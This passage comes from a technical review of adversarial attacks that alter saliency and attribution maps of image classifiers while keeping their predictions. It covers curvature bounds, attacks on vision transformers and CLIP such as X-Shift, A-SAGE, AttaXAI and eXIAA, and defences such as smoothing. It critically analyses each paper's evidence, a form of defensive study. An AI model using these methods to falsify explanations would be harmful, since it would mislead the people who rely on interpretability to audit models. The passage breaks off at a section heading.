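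Whether the attack gets stronger as images get larger depends on how the pixels are scaled. If larger images had the same overall length, each pixel value would have to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$. A budget set as a fixed percentage of the pixel range would shrink too, which would cancel the attack's growth and make noise weaker. The ratio of the attack's effect to the noise's effect is $\sqrt d$ either way, and it is the more dependable part of the argument.

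By this reasoning, the largest possible advantage is 7 times as large for a 224 by 224 image as for a CIFAR-10 image. The crafted perturbations did affect CIFAR-10 maps less, but this is only weak evidence for the reasoning.

### Why the prediction can stay the same

In the one-unit model, the perturbation that changes the gradient most is also the one that changes the class score most. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that an attacker therefore can't alter the interpretation independently of the prediction there. They consider a two-layer network next, with $h$ hidden units, weights $w_j$ into unit $j$ and a weight $a_j$ from that unit to the score:

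$$S = \sum_{j=1}^{h} a_j\, g(w_j^\top x)$$

If the weight vectors are perpendicular to one another, each of them is an eigenvector of the Hessian. The most curved direction is the weight vector of a single unit, the one with the largest value of $|a_j\, g''(w_j^\top x)|\,\|w_j\|^2$. The gradient of the score, on the other hand, is a mixture of all the units' weights:

$$\nabla S = \sum_{j=1}^{h} a_j\, g'(w_j^\top x)\, w_j$$

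The paper concludes only that the two directions generally aren't parallel, but one can compute the angle between them if all $h$ units contribute equally to the gradient. Its cosine is $1/\sqrt h$, so the angle is 45 degrees for two units, 72 for ten and 84 for a hundred. With many units, the direction that changes the map most has little effect on the score at first.

Perpendicular weights require fewer hidden units than inputs. The researchers' CIFAR-10 network doesn't meet that condition, because its first layer applies 96 filters across the whole image and so has far more units than the 3,072 input values. They therefore directly measured the angle between the direction of steepest change in the saliency map and the direction of steepest change in the score. They did this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, after replacing the network's ReLUs with softplus and retraining it. The two directions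 were generally close to perpendicular.

In a space with 3,072 dimensions, two directions chosen at random are usually within a degree or two of perpendicular. We would therefore expect an angle near 90 degrees between two unrelated directions.

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* is compatible with this, even though it finds that the gradient aligns well with the most curved direction. Its results are again for the loss. In a two-class ReLU network, away from the bends, the loss depends on the image only through the difference between the two class scores, which is locally linear. The loss then behaves exactly like the one-unit model. Its gradient and its only curved direction are parallel, and moving along them scales every pixel's score by the same factor. With more classes, this should hold approximately when two of them have nearly all the probability. Curvature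 along the gradient does little to relocate attribution, so a large eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian can make a map of the loss look easier for an attacker to move than it is.

An attacker doesn't need the most curved direction to be at a right angle to the gradient. Of the $d$ independent directions in which an image can change, only the one along the gradient changes the score to first order. If the most curved direction is at 45 degrees to the gradient, the attacker can take a step along it, remove the part that lies along the gradient and lengthen the rest to the original size. The new step still goes 71 per cent as far in the most curved direction.

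Even a perpendicular step preserves the score only to first order. A step $\delta$ also changes it by about $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, which can be large where the curvature is large. In the two-unit model, the first-order term lowers the score by 0.92, the second-order term raises it by 0.79, and the remaining terms raise it by about 0.13. The score falls to 1.386 halfway through the step and returns to 1.627 only at the end. To keep the output constant throughout, the attacker has to follow a curved path.

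### The surface of constant output

Dombrowski and colleagues base their theory on such paths. Images with the same class score form a surface in the space of images, just as points at the same altitude form a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface at every point. If an attacker can turn the gradient sharply by moving an image a short distance along the surface, the surface must bend sharply somewhere along the way.

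They scale the gradient to length 1, which removes changes that affect all pixels equally, and call the result $n(x)$. The principal curvatures of the surface describe how fast $n$ turns as the image moves along the surface in different directions. For a softplus network whose gradient has a length of at least $c$ near the image $p$, their theorem limits the change between $p$ and another image $p_0$ on the same surface:

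$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\kappa_{\max}|\; d_g(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d_g(p, p_0)$$

Here $\kappa_{\max}$ is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value near $p$, $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. (The neighbourhood of $p$ must also contain a connected piece of the surface.)

The proof first bounds the size of the Hessian by $\beta$ times a constant that depends on the weights of all the layers, since the second derivative of softplus is proportional to $\beta$. It then shows that the curvature of the surface is the Hessian along the surface divided by the length of the gradient. Dividing by the length makes sense because the same sideways change turns a short vector more than a long one. Since the gradient's length is at least $c$, no principal curvature can exceed the bound on the Hessian divided by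 $c$. Finally, the proof adds up the turning of $n$ along the path, which is at most the largest curvature times the path's length.

The two-unit model satisfies the first inequality. The straight line between the original and the attacked image is 2.83 long, and the shortest path along the surface is about 2.92. The largest curvature is 0.31, so by the theorem, $n$ can change by at most 0.92. It changes by 0.84, a turn of 50 degrees. The two lengths are close here, but Dombrowski and colleagues note that the path along a strongly curved surface can be much longer than the straight line. Two images that look nearly identical may then have very different maps.

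For the one-unit model, the limit is zero. The output depends only on $w^\top x$, so the surfaces of constant output are flat and $n$ is the same everywhere. The theorem thus gives the right answer where the size of the Hessian alone would be misleading.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, restate the theorem for a different surface, the graph of the class score over the space of images. They describe the two versions as locally equivalent, but they aren't for the one-unit model, where the graph curves because its slope gets steeper or shallower while the direction of the gradient never changes. Their version makes it easier to connect a map's stability to other work on the Hessian, but it also counts changes that normalisation would remove.

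The second inequality is probably much looser than the first because it multiplies worst cases across the layers. Ghorbani and colleagues, who derive a similar limit for the gradient, warn that such limits are rarely tight in practice. The limit also grows without bound as $\beta$ increases and softplus approaches ReLU, so there is no finite limit for an ordinary ReLU network. Lowering $\beta$ tightens the limit, which is why smoothing is a natural defence. The theorem covers only the gradient map. Dombrowski and colleagues expect similar results for methods that pass credit backwards, because their attacks worked on those too, but they leave the theory to future work.

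### An upper bound does not make every target reachable

The theorem puts an upper limit on how far a map can change, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular change is possible. In the two-unit model, an attacker can shift attribution between A and B, but the pattern within each region is the same in every map. Even though the surface is curved, the attacker can't make the left half of A brighter than the right half or make the map spell out a sentence, however large the perturbation.

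To first order, an attacker can change the map only by values that $H\delta$ can take. If only a few directions were curved, the map could change in only a few ways. Dombrowski and colleagues copied the maps of randomly chosen photographs, so the networks they attacked must have had many usable directions, either at the original image or along the search path. This is an experimental finding about trained networks and doesn't follow from the theorem.

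*Local Additive Feature Attribution* blurs this distinction. It presents the experiments as a numbered "Result", which states that for typical images and standard gradient-based maps of ReLU networks, there is a small perturbation that nearly preserves the prediction and changes the map by at least $C$, where $C$ can be arbitrarily large. This would be a lower bound on the change, but Dombrowski and colleagues proved an upper bound, and neither of the two papers cited for the Result contains a lower bound. The taxonomy describes the statement as a summary of the cited constructions and gives no proof.

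Even without normalisation, a perturbation cannot change a fixed network's gradient map by an arbitrary amount. A ReLU network has a finite number of linear pieces, each with one gradient, so two of its gradient maps can differ by no more than the largest difference between the gradients of any two pieces. A theorem would have to specify which images count as typical, which maps are reachable and how large a perturbation they require. The claim about the prediction is sound, because the output of a network with bounded gradients changes at most in proportion to the size of the perturbation.

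### Measured differences between attack and noise

Mehrpanah and colleagues measured sensitivity to both attacks and random perturbations. They trained a ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and tested 500 images. Their score scales the original and the perturbed map to length 1 and takes the distance between them, minus a very small penalty for changes in the output. It can't exceed 2, and the swap in the two-unit model would score 0.84. The averages for the network without any defence were:

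| Saliency method | Attack | Random perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.03 | 0.07 |

For the simple gradient, the attack changed the map 2.7 times as much as noise did. A factor of several hundred can occur only while both changes are small. Noise already scored 0.23 out of a maximum of 2, so no attack could have scored more than about 9 times as high. The gap is wider for Grad-CAM, perhaps because its coarse cells average out most of the effect of noise.

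Across images, the simple gradient's score had a standard deviation of 0.54 under attack and 0.03 under noise. Noise samples thousands of directions at once, so its effect is nearly the same from image to image. The attack's effect varies more because it depends on how curved the class score is around each image and on whether the search finds the right direction.

For the last three methods in the table, random perturbations changed the maps more than the attack did. If both had the same size limit, the attack can't have found the worst perturbation, which changes the maps at least as much as any random one. The attack's settings may explain why. It took ten steps of size 0.01 within a permitted radius of 1, so if 0.01 was the length of each step, it covered at most a tenth of the available distance. The maps also came from the logarithm of the class probability. Its softmax curvature nearly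 vanishes on confident predictions, so the search may have had little to guide it.

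## Transformers, vision-language models and attackers with less access

Most of the attacks so far targeted convolutional networks whose weights the attacker could access. Many newer image models are transformers, for which people often use other kinds of saliency map. An attacker may also see only a model's answers and saliency maps. Researchers have disturbed maps in both situations, but they have less evidence that an attacker can choose which image regions the maps highlight.

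### Attention as a saliency map

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224 by 224 picture becomes 196 tokens. The network adds one more, the class token, and computes the prediction from it at the end.

In every layer, attention passes information between tokens. Each attention head computes a score $z_{ij}$ for how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$, and softmax turns each token's scores into weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one. The class token's weights therefore already resemble a saliency map, with one value per patch.

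A common size of vision transformer has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which makes 144 such maps per picture. *Attention rollout*, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, combines them. It averages the heads of each layer into one matrix $A_l$ and multiplies the layers together:

$$R = \hat A_L \cdots \hat A_2 \hat A_1, \qquad \hat A_l = \tfrac12\,(A_l + I)$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the shortcut that carries each token unchanged past the attention step. The saliency map is the class token's row of $R$.

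*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) points out that neither raw attention nor rollout depends on the class, so for a photo of a dog and a cat, the map is the same whichever animal the user asks about. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM also work on transformers, and they depend on the class.

Changing attention with gradients is difficult for a reason similar to the one with ReLU. The derivative of an attention weight $a_{ij}$ with respect to its own score is $a_{ij}(1-a_{ij})$, so a patch that gets 0.1 per cent of the attention has a derivative of only about 0.001. *Corrupting Attention* (2026), which attacks object-detection transformers, therefore optimises the scores before the softmax. It computes a corrupted target from the clean picture and holds it fixed. The optimisation ignores the detector's output, so the prediction can change.

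A visible patch can also attract attention. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021), an adversarial patch drew the attention of DeiT, a family of vision transformers, to itself, while a ResNet's saliency maps hardly moved. The attacker chooses where attention goes by placing the patch. But the patch is designed to change the label, and a map that highlights the cause of a wrong label isn't misleading.

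### Similarity maps in CLIP

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for texts. Both produce vectors of length 1, and the inner product of an image vector and a text vector measures how well the image fits the text. To classify an image, the user compares it with texts such as "a photo of a bench" and takes the best match.

The same comparison gives a saliency map if each patch has its own vector $z_p$. The score of patch $p$ for a text with vector $t$ is $s_p = z_p^\top t$. In *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) arrange these scores in a grid, enlarge it to the size of the picture, and rescale it so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest 1. The grid is 14 by 14 for the model ViT-B/16, 7 by 7 for ViT-B/32 and 16 by 16 for ViT-L/14.

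The rescaling can make small changes look large. If a picture's patch scores range from 0.20 to 0.24, a change of 0.01 moves a patch by a quarter of the colour scale.

These maps locate objects poorly even without an attack. On MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, Li and colleagues found that the object scored on average 21 to 28 points lower than the background for the three models, on a 100-point scale. Maps for class names also resembled the map for an empty text. Li and colleagues' modified version of CLIP's attention makes the object score higher than the background without retraining, but the raw maps may highlight the background in an unaltered picture.

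### How X-Shift redirects a CLIP map

Babadi and Karimipour call their attack on CLIP X-Shift. Its aim is to keep the prediction, such as "bench", while moving the map towards a target text, such as "ground". With $s_i$ for the similarity between patch $i$ and the target text, $P$ for the number of patches and $K$ for the number to brighten, the main term of the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{xai}} = -\frac1K\sum_{i\in \mathrm{Top}K} s_i \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{P-K}\sum_{i\notin \mathrm{Top}K} s_i$$

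Minimising it makes the $K$ patches that already fit the text best more similar to the text, and the other patches less similar. The attacker therefore chooses the region only indirectly, through the text. To highlight the top left corner, for example, the attacker would need a text that fits something there.

The loss has three more terms:

- a prediction term, which is small while the class token still gives the original class a high probability;
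- a patch margin, which penalises every patch that doesn't fit the target text better than any other class text by a set amount;
- an entropy term, which is supposed to concentrate the map on a few patches.

The margin pushes all patches towards the target text, while $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{xai}}$ pushes most of them away from it, so the two partly conflict. The printed signs are also inconsistent. Minimising the entropy term as written would flatten the map, and the printed algorithm increases a loss that is mostly designed to be minimised. The code may well be right, but a reader can't tell from the formulas exactly what the attack optimised.

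### Testing the evidence for X-Shift

The main experiment covers the three CLIP models and three datasets. Babadi and Karimipour measure overlap as the number of patches in both top-$k$ sets divided by the number in either set. If this ratio is $J$, the top-k overlap used elsewhere is $2J/(1+J)$. After that conversion, which is approximate for averages, the share of top patches that stayed in the top $k$ was:

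| Dataset | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66% | 62% | 71% |
| MS-COCO | 76% | 71% | 74% |
| Flickr30k | 91% | 93% | 84% |

These are moderate changes on ImageNet and small ones on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs. They show how much the attacked map differs from the clean one, not whether saliency moved to a chosen region. The paper has no random-noise control. In the experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues, noise alone replaced more than 70 per cent of the top pixels, although CLIP's coarse patches are probably more stable than single pixels.

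Another problem is that the overlap, by the paper's definitions, describes the map for the target text. A person who gets the answer "bench" would normally ask for the map of "bench", and a rearranged map of "ground" doesn't show what that person would see. The example pictures show the bright area moving, but not how often this happens.

The evidence that the prediction stays the same has a similar gap, because attacks that flip the label can change class probabilities just as little. The main table reports that the largest change in any class probability was at most 0.004. When the paper compares X-Shift with ordinary label-flipping attacks, the largest changes for those attacks are only 0.0014 to 0.0061.

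The likely reason is how the paper turns similarities into probabilities. Released CLIP models multiply the similarities by about 100 before the softmax, but the printed prediction term omits this factor. Without it, 80 class names would each have a probability near 0.0125, and raising one similarity by 0.1 would add only about 0.0013 to its probability, so the label could change while every probability stayed nearly the same. Babadi and Karimipour report directly that X-Shift kept the label in two examples, an aeroplane and a cat with "ground" as the target, at $\epsilon = 4$ on the 0 to 255 scale.

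In those two examples, the four ordinary attacks changed the target map more than X-Shift did, but they used a budget of 128, half the full range, so the comparison isn't fair. Random-sign noise at $\epsilon = 4$ would have been a more useful baseline.

The ablation, which removes parts of the loss to see what each contributes, also fails to support the paper's account:

| Loss | Ratio $J$ | Similarity to the target text | Largest probability change |
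|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 0.7857 | 0.2406 | 0.000066 |
| Only $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{xai}}$ | 0.8182 | 0.2405 | 0.000060 |
| Only the prediction and margin terms | 0.7241 | 0.2364 | 0.000540 |

A lower ratio means a larger change, so the variant without $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{xai}}$ changed the map the most. However, the text describes this variant as barely changing the map and calls 0.8182 the strongest shift. The text also attributes the largest probability change to removing the prediction term, but in the table that change belongs to a variant that includes the term.

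One explanation is that the margin term also pushes patches towards the target text, so the third variant was not a prediction-only control. Another is that the differences are too small to mean anything. The three ratios are exactly what a single image would give if 44, 45 and 42 of its top 50 patches stayed in place, which suggests that the whole ablation used only one image. Similarity to the target text does rise slightly with $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{xai}}$, as expected.

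I still expect a well-built attack to move CLIP's saliency maps, because the patch vectors depend smoothly on the image and the gradients are easy to compute. X-Shift plausibly demonstrates this, but it is weak evidence of how well such an attack works.

### What X-Shift needs to know

Babadi and Karimipour describe X-Shift as a grey-box attack, in which the attacker has less than the full model access of a white-box attack but more than the outputs available in a black-box attack. They claim in their introduction that X-Shift needs no access to the model's parameters or architecture. In their threat model, however, the attacker has access to gradients, and the algorithm uses one at every step.

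In practice, computing gradients requires a copy of the weights or a service that returns gradients, and few services would return them. CLIP's weights are public, so an attacker can download them. That makes the attack realistic against systems that use an unmodified CLIP, but it is effectively a white-box attack. If a company has retrained the model privately, the attack depends on whether a perturbation made on the public version also works on the private one.

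### A-SAGE changes the label and the map

A-SAGE relies on this kind of transfer. In *Manipulating the Mind's Eye* (AAAI 2026), Zheng, Li and Liu build a perturbation on one transformer and test it on others. The perturbation aims to change both the prediction and the map. They describe this dual attack as the first of its kind, but *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) had already introduced attacks that mislead a classifier and its interpretation method together.

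A-SAGE starts by computing a map of the clean picture with AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. It marks the highest-scoring patches as key patches and the rest as background. It then minimises

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\mathrm{class}} + 0.4\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{attn}} + 0.6\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{lrp}}$$

The first term lowers the score and the probability of the true class. The second spreads attention more evenly over the tokens by raising its entropy in every layer and head. The third is the average relevance of the key patches minus that of the background patches, so minimising it shifts relevance from the key patches to the background. The attack takes 12 steps with a budget of $\epsilon = 16$.

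The success rates count only misclassifications, not whether the map moved. Perturbations made on the transformer CaiT-S changed the label of 79.4 per cent of 1,000 ImageNet pictures on ViT-B/16, 91.2 per cent on DeiT-B and 49.7 per cent on the convolutional network ResNet-50. With ViT-B/16 as the source, the rates were much lower, at 46.0 per cent on DeiT-B and 21.6 per cent on ResNet-50, and an existing attack did better on both models.

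Zheng and colleagues report the cosine similarity between relevance maps before and after the attack, on the models they used to build the perturbations. The values clustered around zero, which is consistent with the attack either scrambling the map or replacing it with one the attacker chose.

They also say that the new map appears to justify the wrong label. In their main example, the network misclassifies an espresso as eggnog and its attention moves to the white froth. But the loss has no term that rewards this effect. The attack doesn't choose the wrong label, and it computes relevance for the true class throughout, so it never optimises the map for "eggnog". In the same example, another model's attention spread into the background instead. To test the claim independently, researchers could ask people whether the maps support the wrong label.

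### Transfer between models and saliency methods

A perturbation that transfers would let an attacker work on a downloaded model and then submit the picture to a private one. For X-Shift, the share of the top patches that stayed in place was:

| Model that produced the perturbation | Tested on ViT-B/16 | Tested on ViT-B/32 | Tested on ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 61% | 83% | 81% |
| ViT-B/32 | 74% | 73% | 77% |
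| ViT-L/14 | 88% | 92% | 64% |

Perturbations crafted on ViT-B/32 changed the other two models' saliency maps almost as much as they changed ViT-B/32's own. Those crafted on ViT-L/14 had little effect on the other models. Without a random-noise control, we can't tell how much of the smaller changes would have occurred with any perturbation of the same size.

Attacks on concept-based explanations give some further evidence of transfer between architectures. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) attacks TCAV, a tool that measures how strongly a concept such as stripes affects a class such as zebra. Perturbations made on the convolutional network InceptionV1 also greatly lowered the stripe score in another convolutional network and in a vision transformer, at every layer tested except one.

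How well an attack transfers between saliency methods seems to depend on how closely related the methods are. In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, perturbations made against the simple gradient moved integrated gradients maps more than they moved maps that average the gradients of many noisy copies of the picture. *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) proposes combining several maps, on the premise that attacks generally transfer poorly between methods.

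Babadi and Karimipour tested whether perturbations crafted against CLIP's similarity maps also change the maps from three other methods, but they report only example pictures. They say those methods produce diffuse, unreliable maps for CLIP even on clean pictures, so a changed map is hard to interpret.

These experiments show that disruption of saliency maps can transfer between models, but none shows that a perturbation crafted to highlight a chosen region in one model's map also highlights that region in another's. An attacker without access to the target model would need this to relocate its saliency map.

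### Evolving a perturbation from outputs and maps

An attacker does not need a substitute model if the real one returns a saliency map with every answer. AttaXAI, the evolutionary attack by Vitrack Tamam and colleagues, uses these maps and needs no substitute. It takes another picture's map as its target and minimises almost the same loss as Dombrowski and colleagues, but estimates its gradient from samples instead of computing it.

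In each round, it makes $\lambda$ copies $z_k$ of the current picture $\hat x$ by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. It sends them all to the model and calculates the loss $\mathcal L$ of each. The estimated gradient is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{\lambda\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^{\lambda}\mathcal L(z_k)\,(z_k - \hat x)$$

Copies with a high loss get more weight, so stepping against $\hat g$ moves the picture away from them. The noise also moves the copies across the bends of many ReLUs, so the attacker doesn't need softplus.

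A single random perturbation leaves the map mostly in place, but an attack can steer the map by combining the results of many, because each sample contains a little information about the right direction. The process is slow. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, an estimate from 100 randomly perturbed copies would have only about 2.6 per cent of its length along the true gradient, compared with typically 0.26 per cent for a single random direction.

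Vitrack Tamam and colleagues attacked VGG-16 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, and VGG-16 and MobileNet on CIFAR-100, which has small pictures from 100 classes. They tested five saliency methods, which were the simple gradient, gradient times input, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT. They used 100 random pairs of pictures for each combination of network and method. The predicted class never changed. They allowed 50,000 queries per picture, but in many runs the distance to the target stopped falling after about 25,000.

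Their example maps closely resemble the targets, but the averages are less convincing. This table gives the mean squared error between the attacked map and its target:

| Network and dataset | After 10,000 queries | After 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | $1.2\times10^{-9}$ | $7.9\times10^{-10}$ |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | $7.5\times10^{-10}$ | $5.6\times10^{-10}$ |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | $1.1\times10^{-6}$ | $8.2\times10^{-7}$ |
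| MobileNet, CIFAR-100 | $1.4\times10^{-6}$ | $1.0\times10^{-6}$ |

On ImageNet, AttaXAI reuses the loss weights of Dombrowski and colleagues, whose maps sum to one. If AttaXAI's maps also sum to one, an error of $7.9\times10^{-10}$ corresponds to a typical difference of 0.000028 per pixel, which is larger than the average score of 0.00002. A map with that much error could still have the right bright areas, since a few very bright pixels can dominate it, but the error alone doesn't show that the copy is close. The error between the two maps before the attack would have been a helpful comparison.

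AttaXAI doesn't cap the change to each pixel either. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the reported distance between the original and altered images grew from 0.017 after 20,000 queries to 0.033 after 50,000. If this is a mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.033 means a typical pixel change of about 46 out of 255. If it was measured after the usual rescaling of the network's inputs, the change is about 10. Both exceed a budget of $\epsilon = 8$, so these results don't show what an attacker without gradients can do within that budget.

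The manipulated maps came closest to their targets with the simple gradient. With guided backpropagation on VGG-16 and ImageNet, the errors were about ten times as large as with the other methods.

*Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023) uses evolutionary search for the opposite goal, changing the label while keeping the map similar to the original.

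### A one-step attack with a second picture

eXIAA needs far fewer queries and doesn't search for a perturbation step by step. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, first find the class that the model ranks second for a picture. For a dog, this might be "cat". They take a picture that the model classifies as a cat with high confidence, compute its saliency map and pick the entries with the highest positive attribution. At those places only, they blend a little of the cat picture $\bar x$ into the dog picture $x$:

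$$\hat x = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\bar x$$

With $\alpha = 0.03$, no pixel value can change by more than 7.65 on the 0 to 255 scale, so this setting fits within $\epsilon = 8$. The attacker only adds features that the model associates with another class and can't choose where the attribution moves as a result.

Pesce and colleagues tested one random ImageNet picture from each of 500 classes and compared the attack with Gaussian noise. They measured the total absolute change in the map as a percentage of the original map's total. DeepLIFT SHAP is a variant of DeepLIFT that averages over several reference pictures. At $\alpha = 0.03$, the results for two methods were as follows:

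| Method and share of positive entries blended | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | ViT-B/16, attack | ViT-B/16, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient, 1% | 24.9% | 22.2% | 22.3% | 8.8% |
| Simple gradient, 20% | 56.4% | 45.7% | 57.7% | 30.3% |
| DeepLIFT SHAP, 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 25.9% | 11.0% |
| DeepLIFT SHAP, 20% | 49.0% | 41.9% | 88.6% | 41.1% |

On the transformer, the attack changed the maps about twice as much as noise did. On ResNet-18, the attack's advantage was small, and noise did better with DeepLIFT SHAP when the attack changed few entries. These comparisons may slightly favour the attack, because it altered the pictures more than the noise did, as measured by structural similarity.

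The percentages also include uniform brightening, which normalisation would remove, so the larger changes on ViT-B/16 don't prove that attribution moved farther there.

At this setting, the model's confidence in the original class changed by less than 2.5 percentage points on average for both methods. With $\alpha = 0.15$, the average change reached 17 points on ResNet-18, and the blended features became easier to notice.

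### Levels of access compared

The region attack by Ghorbani and colleagues is in the first row for comparison.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Choice of destination | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region attack | The model's gradients | A region of the picture | Label check at the end |
| X-Shift | The model's gradients | Indirect, through a text | Term in the loss; label kept in two reported examples |
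| A-SAGE | Gradients of the model or a substitute, and the true label | None | Changed on purpose |
| AttaXAI | Output scores and maps for up to 50,000 altered copies | A complete target map | Label kept in all runs |
| eXIAA | Predictions, maps and a pool of other pictures | None | Small average change in confidence at low $\alpha$ |

"Black-box" attackers can have very different levels of access. AttaXAI cannot work against a service that returns only a label. If a service shows the heat map as a coloured image, AttaXAI gets less precise scores than Vitrack Tamam and colleagues assumed, and a query limit could make 50,000 attempts impractical. eXIAA would fit within most query limits, but it can only disrupt the map. Among attacks that don't use gradients, choosing where the highlighted region moves has so far required many thousands of queries per image.

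## Defences: smoothing, training and guarantees

Crafted perturbations move a saliency map by exploiting the curvature of the class score. A defender can compute the map from a smoother version of the network, train the network to respond less to small changes, or try to prove a limit on how far the map can move. Ordinary adversarial training has done best against attacks with a chosen target region, but this result is only for tiny images and Grad-CAM.

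### Computing the map from a smoother network

Attackers replace ReLU with softplus so that they can follow the map's gradient. Dombrowski and colleagues use the same replacement as a defence, with a much lower $\beta$. The ReLU network still makes the prediction, and only the map comes from the softplus copy. Their upper limit on how far a gradient map can turn is proportional to $\beta$, and they find that a $\beta$ of around 1 works well in practice.

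The ReLU version of the two-unit model shows the benefits and drawbacks of smoothing. The inputs to the two units are 1 and −1 for the original image, and the attack swaps them.

| Network used for the map | Region share of A before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 100% | 0% |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Softplus, β = 0.2 | 55% | 45% |

At $\beta = 0.2$ the attack moves only 10 percentage points of attribution. But even before the attack, the map hardly distinguishes the two regions, although the ReLU network used only region A.

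SmoothGrad is an older way to smooth a map. It adds random noise to $N$ copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages them:

$$h_{\mathrm{SG}}(x) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla S(x+\eta_i), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

For a network with a single unit, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two kinds of smoothing are equivalent. With $g(x) = \mathrm{relu}(w^\top x)$ and $g_\beta(x) = \mathrm{softplus}_\beta(w^\top x)$, their Theorem 2 states that

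$$\mathbb E_{\eta\sim p_\beta}\big[\nabla g(x-\eta)\big] = \nabla g_{\beta/\|w\|}(x), \qquad p_\beta(t) = \frac{\beta}{(e^{\beta t/2}+e^{-\beta t/2})^2}$$

The proof uses the fact that softplus is a blurred ReLU. Averaging $\mathrm{relu}(z-t)$ over values of $t$ drawn from the bell-shaped curve $p_\beta$ gives exactly $\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)$, because $p_\beta$ is the second derivative of softplus. In an image, only the component of the noise along $w$ affects the unit, and the unit multiplies it by $\|w\|$, so $\beta$ becomes $\beta/\|w\|$. For deeper networks, no such theorem exists, but Dombrowski and colleagues observed that the two methods produce similar-looking maps.

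The theorem also indicates how much noise SmoothGrad needs to match softplus. The curve $p_\beta$ has a standard deviation of about $1.8/\beta$. Both weight vectors in the two-unit model have length 1, so matching softplus with $\beta = 1$ would take noise with a standard deviation of 1.8 on pixels that range from 0 to 1. Noise with a more practical standard deviation of 0.15 shifts each unit's input by about 0.15, while the attack shifts it by 2. SmoothGrad would therefore have almost no effect on the attack on this model. Moderate noise has more effect in trained networks because many of their units are close to their bends.

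In experiments on VGG-16, lowering $\beta$ recovered the original map from a manipulated image for all six saliency methods. Raising the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect. However, the attacker had built these images to fool the unsmoothed maps, and an attacker who knew about the smoothing would target the smoothed maps instead.

Dombrowski and colleagues tried that too, with 100 attacks each on the plain, softplus and SmoothGrad versions of the simple gradient and of layer-wise relevance propagation. The softplus maps used $\beta = 0.8$. After the attacks, the smoothed maps resembled their targets less than the plain maps did, even though the changes to the pictures were about as large or larger. SmoothGrad and softplus resisted the attacks about equally well, but SmoothGrad needs a pass through the network for every noisy copy, typically 10 to 50, while softplus needs one.

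This is good evidence that smoothing makes copying a map harder. The size of the effect is less certain, because most of the attacks on softplus maps ran for 500 iterations, while most of the original attacks ran for 1,500. A test of a defence should give the attacker at least as many iterations as the original attack, even though an attack on a smoother surface may well converge sooner.

The softplus copy is also a different network. Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus in a trained ResNet-50 and measured a map sensitivity of 0.00, the best possible score, but the network's accuracy on the ten classes of Imagenette fell from 77 to 10 per cent, which is chance. Dombrowski's defence would not reduce accuracy for users, since the ReLU network still makes the predictions, but at such a setting the map would explain a network that classifies at chance. Checking the softplus copy's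 accuracy at the chosen $\beta$ would reveal the problem.

### Combining maps from decoys

*DANCE* also computes many maps of altered copies, but chooses the alterations by optimisation. Each copy, called a decoy, changes some small patches of the picture as far as possible while keeping the activations in a chosen hidden layer almost the same. For every set of patches, the method makes one decoy with brighter pixels and one with darker pixels. A pixel's final score is the range of its scores across all decoys:

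$$Z_i = \max_j E(\tilde x^j)_i - \min_j E(\tilde x^j)_i$$

Here $E$ is the underlying saliency method and $\tilde x^j$ is the $j$-th decoy. A high $Z_i$ therefore means that the pixel's saliency varies a lot, not that it is high. The paper proves that for the simple gradient, $Z_i$ depends mainly on the Hessian, up to a bounded error. In a linear model, every pixel would score zero, however large its weight.

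A second result is that an attack changes $Z_i$ no more than it changes the original score, provided the decoys stay close enough to their images. How close they must stay depends on how far the attack moved the original map. Someone who has only the altered picture doesn't know that distance, so the result offers little assurance in practice.

*DANCE* tested the method on the three attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues, including the region-targeted attack on the bottom right corner. The decoy maps changed less than the plain maps under all three. The test measured only how much the maps changed, not how much attribution reached the corner. The paper also leaves unclear whether the attacks targeted the plain map or the decoy map. Only an attack on the decoy map would show what an attacker who knows about the defence can do.

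### Ordinary adversarial training against a bright square

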